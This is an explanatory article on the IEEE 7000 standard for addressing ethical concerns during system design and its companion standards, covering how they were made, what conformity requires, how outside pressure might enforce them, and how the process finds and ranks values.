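# The IEEE 7000 standards for ethics in system design: how the process works and whether anything enforces it

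## What IEEE 7000 is and what enforcement can mean for a voluntary standard

IEEE 7000 is an engineering standard for organisations that want to address ethical concerns while they are still designing a system. Its official number is IEEE Std 7000-2021, and its title is *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*. It is a process standard, so it sets out steps for a project team to carry out and record, and leaves the properties of the finished product to the team. In outline, the team identifies the human values a planned system would affect, ranks them, turns them into design requirements and records which value each requirement comes from. The standard's purpose clause lists transparency, sustainability, privacy, fairness and accountability as examples of such values, to be considered alongside efficiency and effectiveness, which engineers already consider.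 The standard applies to all kinds of products and services, including artificial intelligence (AI).

IEEE 7000 is voluntary. What could make an organisation follow it anyway depends partly on how engineering standards come about and partly on what counts as enforcement.

### How the IEEE makes a standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with more than 480,000 members in 190 countries, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), took its present form in 1998 and is best known for the standard behind Wi-Fi.

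A new standard starts with a project authorisation request, a short document that states the proposed standard's scope, its purpose and the problem it would solve. IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) PAR Submitter Guidance* explains that a standing committee reviews the request and that no project can start until the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it. The authorisation lasts four years, though a group can ask for more time. Volunteers in a working group then write the draft, which IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022) estimates takes from six months to more than three years. Depending on the project, the voters are either companies, universities and government bodies with one vote each, or individual experts who represent only themselves. Individuals voted on IEEE 7000, so no company endorsed it by voting.

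IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets fairly strict rules for the ballot. No single interest group, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voters. At least 75% of the voters must return a ballot, and fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions. At least 75% of the votes must be yes, excluding abstentions and no votes given without reasons. The drafters must consider every comment, explain each rejection, and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters for another round. A review committee and the Standards Board then make the final decision.

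All this measures agreement among people who chose to take part, not whether the standard works. The IEEE acknowledges in the standard's front matter, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) reprints, that it does not independently test or verify "the soundness of any judgments contained in its standards".

If nobody revises an approved standard within ten years, the Board considers making it inactive at the start of the following calendar year, which for IEEE 7000 would be January 2032. The official record (IEEE, 2021) lists the standard as active and shows no current project for its working group, so a revision does not seem to be under way.

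### "Shall" and "should"

IEEE documents differ in how firmly they are worded. Standards contain mandatory requirements, recommended practices present procedures that the IEEE prefers, and guides describe alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. IEEE SA's rules on wording reserve "shall" for requirements "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard". "Should" marks a course of action that the IEEE recommends but does not necessarily require, "may" gives permission, and "can" expresses a possibility.

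IEEE defines "shall" as marking what must be done "in order to conform" to a standard, so each "shall" in IEEE 7000 binds only organisations that want to conform. An organisation that ignores them all has broken no law or promise, but it cannot truthfully claim conformity.

An organisation that wants to conform to IEEE 7000 has to follow only part of the document. The front matter and all ten annexes, including the one that lists typical ethical values, are "informative", meaning that they contain no requirements. The introduction names five organisational conditions, among them a dedication to ethical values from the top of the organisation and a commitment to allocate enough time and resources. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), who know the standard well, present these in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* as conditions that an organisation seeking compliance must meet. But according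 to the introduction, the standard "can be more easily applied" where such policies exist, and the IEEE labels the introduction as not part of the standard. On that wording, a shortage of time or of interest at the top makes the process harder to carry out but does not in itself break conformity.

### Where the standard came from

IEEE 7000 grew out of a broader effort on the ethics of AI that the IEEE launched early in 2016 and later called the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The roboticist Raja Chatila was its chair and John Havens its executive director. Alan Winfield, who co-chaired one of its committees, was delighted mainly because of the IEEE's international reach. He noted in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a blog post named after the Initiative's main report, that most earlier ethics initiatives had been national.

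That report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, was one of the Initiative's two products. More than a hundred experts contributed to version 1, which IEEE released for public comment on 13 December 2016. The first full edition followed on 25 March 2019. It gives the views of its contributors and is not official IEEE policy. The other product was a set of proposals for standards. The first was P7000, the project that became IEEE 7000, and projects on transparency and data privacy soon followed.

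The Standards Board authorised P7000 on 30 June 2016, more than five months before version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared, so IEEE 7000 did not begin as an engineering version of that report. The two are related, but the standard got most of its ideas from elsewhere.

Many of them came from Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business who co-initiated the project and was vice chair of the working group under its chair, Ali Hessami. By her own account in Technology and Society, the starting point was her textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*, which drew on Value Sensitive Design, a method Batya Friedman and others had been developing since the late 1990s. The method combines conceptual work on whom a technology affects and what the values at stake mean, empirical work on how those people see the matter, and technical work on how particular features support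 or hinder the values.

Two practices in IEEE 7000 come from Value Sensitive Design. The first is finding values from the bottom up, by looking at a particular system and the people around it, whereas many ethics documents begin with a fixed list of principles. The second is conceptual analysis, which fills in what stakeholders leave out. Spiekermann and Winkler think the older method lacked a process that a company could follow in the same way every time. They credit it with more than 200 case studies and great influence, but find no strict route from a value such as privacy to a specific feature of a system. They were promoting a successor, called value-based engineering, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Still, the gap explains why the IEEE 7000 group modelled its processes on an existing systems engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, and put a lot of effort into traceability.

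The group wanted the standard to keep ethical requirements from getting lost between managers, who plan new products in one process, and engineers, who build them in another. After two surveys of its members, it decided early on not to make the standard primarily about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because it thought this would narrow the mission.

Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Researchers tried out a 2018 draft in case studies, and the working group then spent two years revising it, answering more than a thousand comments across three ballots. The Standards Board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, and the IEEE published it on 15 September. Spiekermann counts 154 experts who took part at some point and 77 who voted, with 93% in favour. That is well above the 75% threshold, but the voters included Hessami, Spiekermann and more than a dozen other members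 of the working group, which IEEE rules allow.

In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the standard through a fast-track procedure, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. This edition reproduces the IEEE text. Adoption formally made it an international standard, but it remained voluntary. The IEEE offers its own edition as a free download.

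### What the standard leaves open

IEEE 7000 sets no minimum level of privacy, fairness or safety for a product. The project team writes its own requirements and sets any numerical targets. Suppose two companies each build a voice assistant and decide that users must give informed consent. One could require that nine in ten test users can explain what happens to their recordings, and the other could settle for six in ten. Both can conform if they carry out and document the steps properly. The process limits this freedom somewhat, because teams must consider existing law and ethical guidelines when they rank values. But an outsider who learns only that a product came out of an IEEE 7000 project still knows much more about how the team worked than about how the product behaves.

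The standard also does not help with the technical side of ethical problems. According to its scope clause, which ISO/IEC/IEEE publish with the catalogue entry, it gives no specific instructions for building fairness, privacy or other ethical values into an algorithm. A team building a credit-scoring model can use the process to conclude that fairness matters and to write a requirement about it, but the team must learn elsewhere which mathematical definition of fairness to use and how to train a model that meets it.

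These limits also affect enforcement. A regulator or buyer who insists on IEEE 7000 is requiring developers to follow a process, so the evidence of compliance is mostly paperwork, and a test of the finished product cannot replace it.

### What would count as enforcement

"Use of an IEEE standard is wholly voluntary," according to the front matter of IEEE 7000. The IEEE's rules also keep most penalties out of the text. A standard may not contain contractual terms, such as warranties or conditions of sale, or require users to go to a particular assessment body. So if ignoring IEEE 7000 has consequences, someone other than the IEEE must impose them.

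Many technical standards need little outside enforcement because products that depart from them don't work properly. If a manufacturer departs from the Wi-Fi standard, its device can't connect to other manufacturers' devices, and customers return it. An ethics standard like IEEE 7000 needs outside pressure far more, because skipping it doesn't affect how well a product connects, and users may never find out.

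From here on, *enforcement effect* means a change in what an organisation does because someone else can make it worse off for not following the standard. A credible threat is enough. A company that relabels its existing paperwork as an IEEE 7000 process but designs exactly what it would have designed anyway shows no enforcement effect of the kind that matters for ethics, even if its customers pressed hard for the label.

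The cost can come from several places, and each needs something different to be in place before it can bite.

| Source | Who imposes the cost | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sanction | A court or regulator | A law that refers to the standard, or a court that treats it as a measure of reasonable care |
| Loss of a certificate | A certification body | A scheme that assesses organisations or products against the standard |
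| Loss of a contract | A buyer | A tender or contract that demands conformity |
| Professional discipline | A professional body, licensing board or employer | A code or policy under which ignoring the standard is misconduct |
| Disapproval | Colleagues, clients or the public | People who know the standard and notice when a team skips it |

The rows are not fully independent. Losing a certificate matters little unless a buyer, a regulator or the public cares about it, so its force comes mostly from them. Professional discipline applies to an individual, and changes what the organisation does only if that person has some say over the design. Disapproval is easy to impose and needs no formal process, which also makes it the hardest to detect from outside.

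Organisations can have good reasons to use a standard even when nothing enforces it. A company may adopt IEEE 7000 because its managers expect better products, or because its engineers believe that it is right. Surveys of why organisations use standards tend to find both motives like these and outside pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises a survey with 861 responses. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, while regulatory compliance and supplier requirements justified their day-to-day use. Unlike a wish for quality, compliance and supplier requirements point to enforcement, at least where ignoring them can lead to a penalty or a lost sale. The survey covered standards in general, so it does not show which motives apply to IEEE 7000.

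### The claim to be tested

A common view of voluntary ethics standards is that they have little legal force and work mainly through professional norms and procurement, meaning the rules and habits by which organisations buy things. Applied to IEEE 7000, it rests on three premises:

1. The law does not compel organisations to use the standard.
2. Professional norms change what engineers do.
3. Buyers can demand conformity from their suppliers.

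All three premises sound plausible, but together they do not establish the view. The premise about law concerns compulsion, and law can exert pressure without compelling anyone, for instance if courts begin to treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The premise could also become false without any change to the standard, because public authorities use IEEE standards by reference in laws and regulations, as the IEEE notes in the same front matter where it calls them voluntary.

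The premise about professional norms may hold in general but not for this norm. Engineers may well care what their peers think of a badly designed bridge but have no opinion on whether anybody kept a record of ethical values. An engineer who follows the standard purely out of conviction does change what she does, but that isn't enforcement, because nobody could have penalized her for ignoring it.

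The premise about buyers is only that they *can* demand conformity, which is true because a buyer can put almost any lawful condition into a contract. For procurement to be one of the main ways the standard works, buyers have to make that demand, check the answers they get, and be prepared to walk away from a supplier who refuses. The word "mainly" in the common view would need further support, because it ranks norms and procurement above every other influence. All three premises could be true and the standard could still have almost no enforcement effect if none of the sources of pressure did much.

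## The standards in the series and what each requires

IEEE 7000 is the first in a series of IEEE documents on ethical concerns, numbered in the 7000s. By mid-2026 the series had eleven published documents and more than two dozen projects, which carry a "P" before the number until the Standards Board approves them. The documents differ in subject and in what they require of an organisation, so customers can learn little about a company's practices from a claim that it follows "the IEEE 7000 series".

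### Kinds of document

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) sorts technical standards into five types, including guidelines and formal terminologies. Sorting the IEEE 7000 standards by the evidence an outsider would need to see is more useful for judging whether anyone can enforce them.

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, so the evidence that a team followed it is a record of the steps the team took. IEEE 7002, on privacy in systems that use personal data, and IEEE 7003, on bias, are also process standards. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, many of which an outsider can check on the product itself. IEEE 7005 is a data-governance standard for how employers collect, store, use, share and destroy data about their staff. P7004 would govern data about children and students.

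IEEE 7007 gives people who design ethical robots a shared vocabulary. It consists of ontologies, which are formal sets of concepts with definitions and rules that connect them. It probably contains little that a manufacturer could violate. IEEE 7010 and 7014.1 are recommended practices. A few standards don't fit well into any of these groups, such as IEEE 7009, a technical baseline for fail-safe mechanisms, and IEEE 7012, which is closer to a communication protocol.

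The table below combines the portfolio of AI standards that IEEE showed in January 2026 with *PARs Under Development*, a July 2026 list from IEEE's committee on the social implications of technology. The portfolio still listed 7012 and 7014.1 as projects, so the table follows the newer list for those two. The year in a standard's number is the year the Board approved it, and the publication year can be different. For example, the Board approved 7001-2021 in December 2021, and IEEE (2022) published it the following March.

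| Number | Subject | Kind | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns during system design | Process | Published |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Measurable levels | Published |
| 7002-2022 | Privacy of personal data | Process | Published |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Process | Published |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Data governance | Project (January 2026) |
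| 7005-2021 | Employee data | Data governance | Published |
| 7007-2021 | Concepts for ethical robotics | Vocabulary | Published |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | Concepts and methods | Project (January 2026) |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Technical baseline | Published |
| P7009.1 | Intervention when a system behaves abnormally | Technical capabilities | Project (January 2026) |
| 7010-2020 | Effects on human well-being | Recommended practice | Published |
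| P7010.1 | Using 7010 for environmental and social goals | Recommended practice | Project (July 2026) |
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | Process | Project (July 2026) |
| 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Communication between machines | Published |
| 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Guidance and actions | Published |
| 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI partners | Recommended practice | Published |
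| P7015 | Data and AI literacy | Framework for policy | Project (January 2026) |
| P7016, P7016.1 | Metaverse systems and educational metadata | Method and data schema | Projects (July 2026) |
| P7018 | Security of generative pretrained models | Framework | Project (January 2026) |
| P7017, P7021, P7027, P7030 | Assistive robots, climate projections, robots in homes and schools, extended reality | Recommended practices | Projects (July 2026) |
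| P7019, P7020, P7023, P7024 | Earth law, accuracy in media, human–AI identity, forensic technology | Standards | Projects (July 2026) |
| P7022 | Generative and agentic AI in companies | Requirements and evaluation criteria | Project (July 2026) |
| P7025 | Digital humanism | Recommended practice | Project (July 2026) |
| P7999, P7999.1, P7999.2 | Ethics oversight inside organisations | Standards | Projects (July 2026) |
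| P7100, P7700, P7800–P7803 | Mostly environmental impact, sustainability and neurotechnology | Mixed | Projects (2026) |

### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 applies to any system that makes decisions in response to some input, including robots, chatbots and software that scores loan applications, however closely people supervise it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft standard in *IEEE P7001* while they were still working on it. They defined transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a decision or action, in a form meaningful to the recipient.

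People in different roles need different information, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (little or no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a feature of the system, its documentation or the work that produced it, which the assessor checks for. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already offer and made each higher level harder to meet.

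The requirements for users can grow considerably from one level to another. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes level 1 as "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation". For loan-scoring software, a clear guide with a few examples of how it would treat different applicants might be enough. Level 3 requires a function that briefly and immediately explains to users what the system did last. An applicant whom the software has just turned down could then ask why and get a short answer, so the developer has to build software that can trace what determined each score. The information must also be truthful, so a fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason does not meet the requirement.

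The levels for users are alternatives, so a designer can offer interactive training (level 2) in place of a written guide. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it. In the draft's version for robots, level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements. Level 4 adds the robot's high-level decisions and the reasons for them, in a standard format.

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manufacturer could comply by supplying a decent user manual while providing nothing for accident investigators. Winfield and his co-authors consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and think a company should report its levels for every group. In their example, a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators and explains that it doesn't need levels 4 and 5 because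 the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The levels needed depend on the risk, and the paper recommends an ethical risk assessment to determine them.

Many of 7001's levels describe the product, which makes it easier to enforce than IEEE 7000. A buyer can press the button and see whether an explanation appears. For the same reason, 7001 mostly isn't a "process standard" by the definition used so far, though Winfield's group calls it one because designers are free to choose how they provide each kind of transparency.

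The levels vary in how testable they are. It is easy to check that a robot has a data logger, but much harder to check that information is "accessible". Schor and her co-authors interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems, most of them in Europe, and showed each one a single level in a scenario taken from the standard. Only four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest did not. One engineer couldn't say whether he had provided accessible information, because he had no information about who the users were or what they needed to know. The sample is small, but that doesn't weaken his objection. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a late draft for the European Commission's research service and also wanted tighter definitions of words such as "detailed" and "appropriate".

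### IEEE 7003: a documented search for bias

IEEE (2025) published IEEE 7003 in January 2025. It covers bias in algorithmic systems throughout their life, from first design to retirement.

IEEE's working group for this standard distinguishes productive bias, which guides a system's recommendations as intended, from harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality. For example, software that ranks applicants for a nursing job should favour people with a nursing licence. If it also marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, it may be penalising mothers even though it never uses data on sex or children. The standard is meant to get a team to notice the second effect, decide what to do about it and record the decision.

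The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), lists the main steps. The table pairs each step with what it should produce.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Set up a "bias profile" | A running record of how the team identified, assessed and reduced bias |
| Identify stakeholders and assess risks | A list of who influences the system and whom it affects, with risk assessments that the team updates |
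| Check whether the data represent those people | Documented decisions about which data to include or leave out |
| Monitor for drift | Evidence of performance over time, and retraining where necessary |
| Communicate with users and regulators | Clear documentation of the system's purpose, limits and acceptable use |

"Drift" covers two problems that appear after release. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a hiring tool starts to receive applications from another country. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes, for example when experience with a particular program no longer predicts who will do the job well. Either can make a tool unfair even if it was fair when the team tested it.

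Most of these outputs are documents, and neither the IEEE's summary nor DLA Piper's mentions a maximum amount of bias that a system may have. Soler Garrido and his co-authors found that a January 2022 draft covered data thoroughly, including the search for proxies such as the employment gap above, but they wanted more guidance on choosing fairness metrics and on telling justified bias from unjustified bias. The working group had almost three more years to add that guidance before the Board approved the standard.

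IEEE 3198 (IEEE, 2025), published four months after 7003, contains some of the missing mathematics. It presents widely used definitions of fairness, their corresponding metrics, ways to calculate those metrics, and test cases. It comes from another committee and is not part of the 7000 series.

### IEEE 7010: indicators of well-being

IEEE 7010 is the oldest published standard in the series. It is a recommended practice for finding out whether an AI system makes people's lives better or worse. Its indicators cover conditions well beyond the product, including economic fairness, social equality, ecological health and access to employment.

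The team chooses indicators that suit the system and the people it affects, collects data on them, and uses the results to improve the system. It repeats this from the first concept through to operation. Some of the data are objective, and some come from asking people, such as through surveys or focus groups. The team should check whether it has missed any under-represented groups. If a hospital brought in software to schedule its nurses, the team might track overtime and staff turnover and ask the nurses how satisfied they are with their lives.

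It is hard to tell what caused a change. If the nurses are happier a year later, the software may be the reason, or the hospital may have raised their pay. Soler Garrido's team thought that many of the indicators were too indirect to reveal the risks of a single product and better suited to tracking trends from the wide adoption of AI. But they saw a use for the open-ended questions, which might pick up harms that a more direct risk assessment would miss.

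IEEE 7010 is a weaker basis for enforcement than IEEE 7001. An outsider can check fairly easily that a team carried out the assessment, but the standard doesn't cover whether the team chose the right indicators. A company could therefore measure the effects it expects to look good and still follow every step.

### Recent additions

IEEE 7012-2025 covers how parties offer personal privacy terms and how machines can read and agree to them. For example, a person's browser could send a website the terms on which that person is willing to share data, and the site's software could accept or decline them. Unlike IEEE 7000, the standard would be of little use to a company acting alone, because both sides need software that understands the terms. If it spread widely, companies might therefore come under the kind of pressure that keeps manufacturers to the Wi-Fi standard.

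IEEE 7014-2024 covers systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy, such as a voice assistant that guesses a caller's mood and adjusts its tone. It gives guidance and actions for developing, deploying and retiring these systems ethically. IEEE 7014.1-2026 extends this to general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner, which would seem to include companion chatbots. It is a recommended practice, a less binding kind of document, although the risk of emotional dependence is probably greatest with these systems.

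### Projects on oversight and AI agents

P7999 covers building ethics oversight into an organisation's AI projects. The committee on social implications shares the project with the IEEE Computer Society's AI committee. Two further parts cover the qualifications of individuals (P7999.1) and the certification of organisations (P7999.2). These projects could fill a gap in IEEE 7000, whose introduction describes commitment from senior management as helpful but does not make it a condition of conformity. If the finished P7999 contains firm requirements on oversight, a company that wanted to conform would have to show that someone is responsible for ethics, and perhaps that this person is qualified.

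P7022 would set requirements and evaluation criteria for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in business applications. Agentic systems carry out tasks with some independence. If the criteria turn out to be measurable enough, P7022 could be more like 7001 than 7000.

P7025 is broader and newer, approved as a project by the Standards Board on 4 June 2026. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Digital Humanism Principles to Digital Systems*, as the project is titled, takes a set of principles from a European research initiative and specifies how organisations can apply them when they govern, buy, develop or use digital systems. The principles include privacy, fairness, human agency, environmental sustainability and dignity in digital work. The document is also meant to include example indicators. P7025 starts from an existing list of values, whereas an IEEE 7000 team has to find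 the values at stake in its own system. An organisation could use the list to check what its team found. It could also adopt the list and skip the search, which would be quicker but would defeat much of the purpose of IEEE 7000.

### Delays and missing numbers

Work on the series has been slow. IEEE 7001 took five years from authorisation to approval. IEEE 7003 took seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research group whose former fellow Ansgar Koene chaired the project. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) dates P7008, the project on nudging, to 2017, and the IEEE still listed the project as unfinished in January 2026.

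P7011, on rating the trustworthiness of news sources, was still a project in July 2026 and had only an acting chair. P7015, on data and AI literacy, is late, but the IEEE has not withdrawn it. The minutes of the Standards Board's September 2025 meeting record a recommendation to extend it until 31 December 2026 (IEEE, 2025). Its authorisation will run out then unless the project gets more time or the Board approves a finished standard. The minutes also include recommendations for the same deadline for P7030, on extended reality, and a deadline of 31 December 2027 for P7010.1.

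Those minutes also list seven projects for withdrawal, none from the 7000 series. However, the January portfolio skips the numbers 7006 and 7013 without explanation. The IEEE may have dropped projects with those numbers.

Slow drafting matters more for these standards than for one on power plugs. A standard that takes seven years to write and stays active for ten will have to cover systems its drafters could hardly have foreseen. When Winfield's group drafted 7001, it judged that robots able to answer "why did you just do that?" were beyond the state of the art. The group aimed ahead of practice at the time, but only as far as the medium term.

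### How far the parts fit together

IEEE 7000 does not require any other standard in the series. It could hardly have required 7001, 7002 or 7003, which the Board approved later. The links between the others are loose too. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says 7001 "complements and extends" the rest of the series. IEEE 7010 refers to the transparency project and advises teams to consider transparency, privacy and bias when they plan data collection. The paper by Winfield and his colleagues refers to a British standard, BS 8611, rather than IEEE 7000 for a method of ethical risk assessment.

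A team can still combine the standards. For the credit-scoring model, it could use IEEE 7000 to establish that fairness and transparency matter to applicants, 7003 to look for bias and document it, 3198 to calculate a fairness metric, and 7001 to decide what kind of explanation an applicant should get. However, the team can conform to IEEE 7000 without using any of the other three.

The projects in the series increasingly overlap. P7011 and P7020 both deal with the reliability of news and media, P7017 and P7027 with how people interact with robots, and P7025 covers much of the same ground as IEEE 7000. This is probably partly because the IEEE spreads the work across different committees. A committee of its Vehicular Technology Society is responsible for 7001, a software engineering committee for 7003 and the social implications committee for P7025. Some projects do explicitly limit their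 scope. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Implementing Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Long-Term Climate Projections*, the page for P7021, excludes model accuracy and other technical performance.

Overlap between the standards is mostly a nuisance for design teams. It is a bigger problem for outsiders trying to hold a company accountable, because the company can choose whichever standard is easiest to satisfy and still mention the series in its brochure. To make that claim meaningful, a buyer has to specify the standard and, for 7001, the stakeholder group and transparency level.

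The four standards in the series that Soler Garrido and his co-authors examined vary in quality. They judged 7000 mature and detailed, 7001 mature but vague in places, the draft of 7003 promising but unfinished, and 7010 too general to be much use in judging an individual product. They assessed the standards against the European Union's proposed AI Act, which some of the documents predate, so a poor match does not necessarily make a standard bad. But their complaints about vague terms and generic indicators would apply under any law.

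### Which texts are free

The IEEE gives away 7000, 7001 and 7003 through its GET programme. Some resellers charge for the same texts. mystandards.biz's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025) offers the 59 pages of 7003 for 108 US dollars before tax. The retailer en-standard.eu's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* page even repeats the IEEE's notice that 7001 is available through GET. A company therefore can't cite the price of the document as a reason for ignoring any of these three standards, though it would still have to pay staff to apply it.

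## How the IEEE 7000 process finds and ranks ethical values

IEEE 7000 divides a project team's work into five processes. ISO/IEC/IEEE give each one its own clause in the international edition:

1. *Concept of Operations (ConOps) and Context Exploration* (clause 7): the team describes how the planned system would work, where people would use it and whom it would affect.
2. *Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization* (clause 8): the team and its stakeholders find the values at stake, and stakeholders and managers rank them.
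3. *Ethical Requirements Definition* (clause 9): the team turns the ranked values into requirements.
4. *Ethical Risk-Based Design* (clause 10): the team works out what could stop the system from meeting those requirements and designs against it.
5. *Transparency Management* (clause 11): the team records its decisions and shares them with the people concerned.

The fifth process runs alongside the other four. Winkler (2023) adds in his doctoral thesis, *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, that teams following the standard are expected to repeat earlier steps when the context, value priorities or technical needs change. Winkler wrote the thesis under Spiekermann and had served on the working group, so his criticisms of the standard are more credible than his praise.

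The team settles on its values in the first two processes. If it overlooks a value there, it will probably never write a requirement for that value, however careful its later work is.

### The organisation and the Value Lead

The introduction to IEEE 7000 lists several conditions that make the process easier to apply: support from the top, enough time and resources, a readiness to include many stakeholders, an open and inclusive project culture, and a commitment to quality. Support from the top matters because an engineer who learns that customers dislike a feature can do little about it if her manager has already promised the feature to investors.

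Clause 6 sets out the roles on the team. The most unusual is the Value Lead, who guides everyone through the process and brings expertise on values. This person should bridge the gap between "engineering, management and ethical values", but should not be "the person in charge of ethics", because the whole team shares that job. Spiekermann and Winkler want a Value Lead to know moral philosophy well enough to apply it, to understand the technical details of principles such as privacy, and to understand system development well, a combination of skills that few people have.

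*Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, a guide for software teams, lists other roles in the standard, including a Top Management Champion, a Risk Lead and a Moderator. It also suggests how they could match the roles in Scrum, a common way of organising software work. For example, Scrum's product owner could act as Senior Product Manager, Risk Lead and User Advocate, though the guide raises the possibility that this would create conflicting goals. It probably would, because the person under pressure to ship the product would also have to speak for the people it might harm.

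### Exploring the context

A concept of operations is a broad outline, in words or diagrams, of how an organisation expects a system to work. If a fashion retailer wanted an app to locate older customers in its shop so that staff could help them, the outline would show what data the app collects, where the data go and what the staff do with them.

The team then has to imagine the system in use. According to Winkler, the standard recommends looking 10 to 20 years ahead, assuming a significant market share, and considering every region where the organisation plans to sell the system. The assumption about market share matters because some harms appear only when a system is widely used. An app that tracks where a customer is standing reveals little about her if it runs in one shop, but if it runs in every shop in the city, the company behind it can reconstruct how she spends her week.

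Software projects normally begin with studies of financial and technical feasibility. IEEE 7000 adds legal, social and environmental ones, which give managers a documented reason to drop a bad project before anyone has built much.

The team also examines its suppliers, because few organisations build a whole system themselves. Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, describes a university admissions office that wanted software to assess applicants' motivation letters. The project fed a year's letters into an outside AI service, which returned scores for motivation and personality. The project lead knew almost nothing about how the service calculated them, except that its maker had trained it on Twitter data. Spiekermann thinks an organisation in this position should try to get a say in the training data and the algorithm, and give up the partnership if it can't.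 Winkler sees a danger in examining suppliers this early, because a team that has spent weeks assessing a payment service may end up using it before knowing what the system needs.

The process works best when the team knows where people will use the system, and Winkler notes that the standard is described as most applicable to such cases. It suits general-purpose technology poorly. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) give the example of computer vision, which could end up in cancer detection or in military drones. They recommend considering possible uses as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains or applies the system for a known industry. By then, the developer of the underlying technology may have finished its work.

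### Choosing the stakeholders

Stakeholders are the people and organisations that can affect a system or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. One trial of the method involved a Viennese telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. Its direct stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on exam days, and older people who would benefit from the service but had no internet access. Young doctors were indirect stakeholders because they had not had time to earn a good rating.

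Spiekermann and Winkler also want the discussion to include critics, such as campaign groups that speak for minorities. Everyone should have an equal chance to take part and to question what others claim. This idea comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described the conditions under which discussions are settled by arguments rather than by rank or hidden agendas. Spiekermann adds that a team should treat any unease about discussing its plans with critics as a warning sign.

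The organisation still chooses whom to invite, and the standard seems to offer fairly little help with this. Winkler lists five methods for identifying stakeholders in Value Sensitive Design, including interviews and brainstorming, but only feasibility studies in IEEE 7000. Value Sensitive Design, the older method, also covers future generations, other species and people whom society stigmatises. A team can borrow these ideas, but a company that doesn't want to hear from its critics is unlikely to do so.

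### Three moral questions and an optional fourth

Once the stakeholders are in the room, the team asks them about the system. Spiekermann and Winkler derive three questions from moral theories. Slightly simplified, they are:

- *Utilitarianism*, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
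- *Virtue ethics*, which is about good character: how would the system affect people's character in the long run?
- *Duty ethics*, which is associated with Immanuel Kant: does the system affect any personal maxims, or rules of conduct, that are so important that society should preserve them?

The theories complement each other to some extent. In the telemedicine trial, the utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the virtue question produced the most original ones, such as the concern that doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest. Someone who thought only about costs and benefits to patients could easily miss that risk.

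These questions use only a small part of each theory. A utilitarian would weigh the benefits and harms to choose an action, whereas people answering the first question only list them. Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone follow a maxim, which is much more demanding than asking which maxims people care about. This is convenient for a project team, which doesn't have to decide which theory is correct. But a company can't say that utilitarians or Kantians would approve of its product just because it asked the questions.

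All three theories come from the Western canon, so the standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical outlook. The question, as Spiekermann (2020) words it in *Value-based Engineering*, is which forms of conduct the system should foster or prevent, given the market's religious, spiritual or common traditions. This question is optional, but according to the introduction, the standard requires teams to consider values relevant to the culture where they will deploy the system.

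Spiekermann and Winkler respond to the charge of Western bias by arguing that virtue ethics at this level of abstraction exists in most traditions. They compare Aristotle's person of practical wisdom with the Confucian *junzi* and the Buddhist idea of proper conduct, *sīla*. They also expect people from different cultures to name different duties. This is a reasonable reply, but a question about "personal maxims" may still suit someone who thinks of ethics as individual conviction better than someone who thinks of it mainly as obligations to family and community. The telemedicine trial can't settle the matter, because the researchers used only the three Western questions.

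### Core values, value qualities and value dispositions

Analyzing even a simple system tends to produce a long list of values. IEEE 7000 sorts them using separate terms for what people ultimately care about, the ways it shows up, and the features that make it possible.

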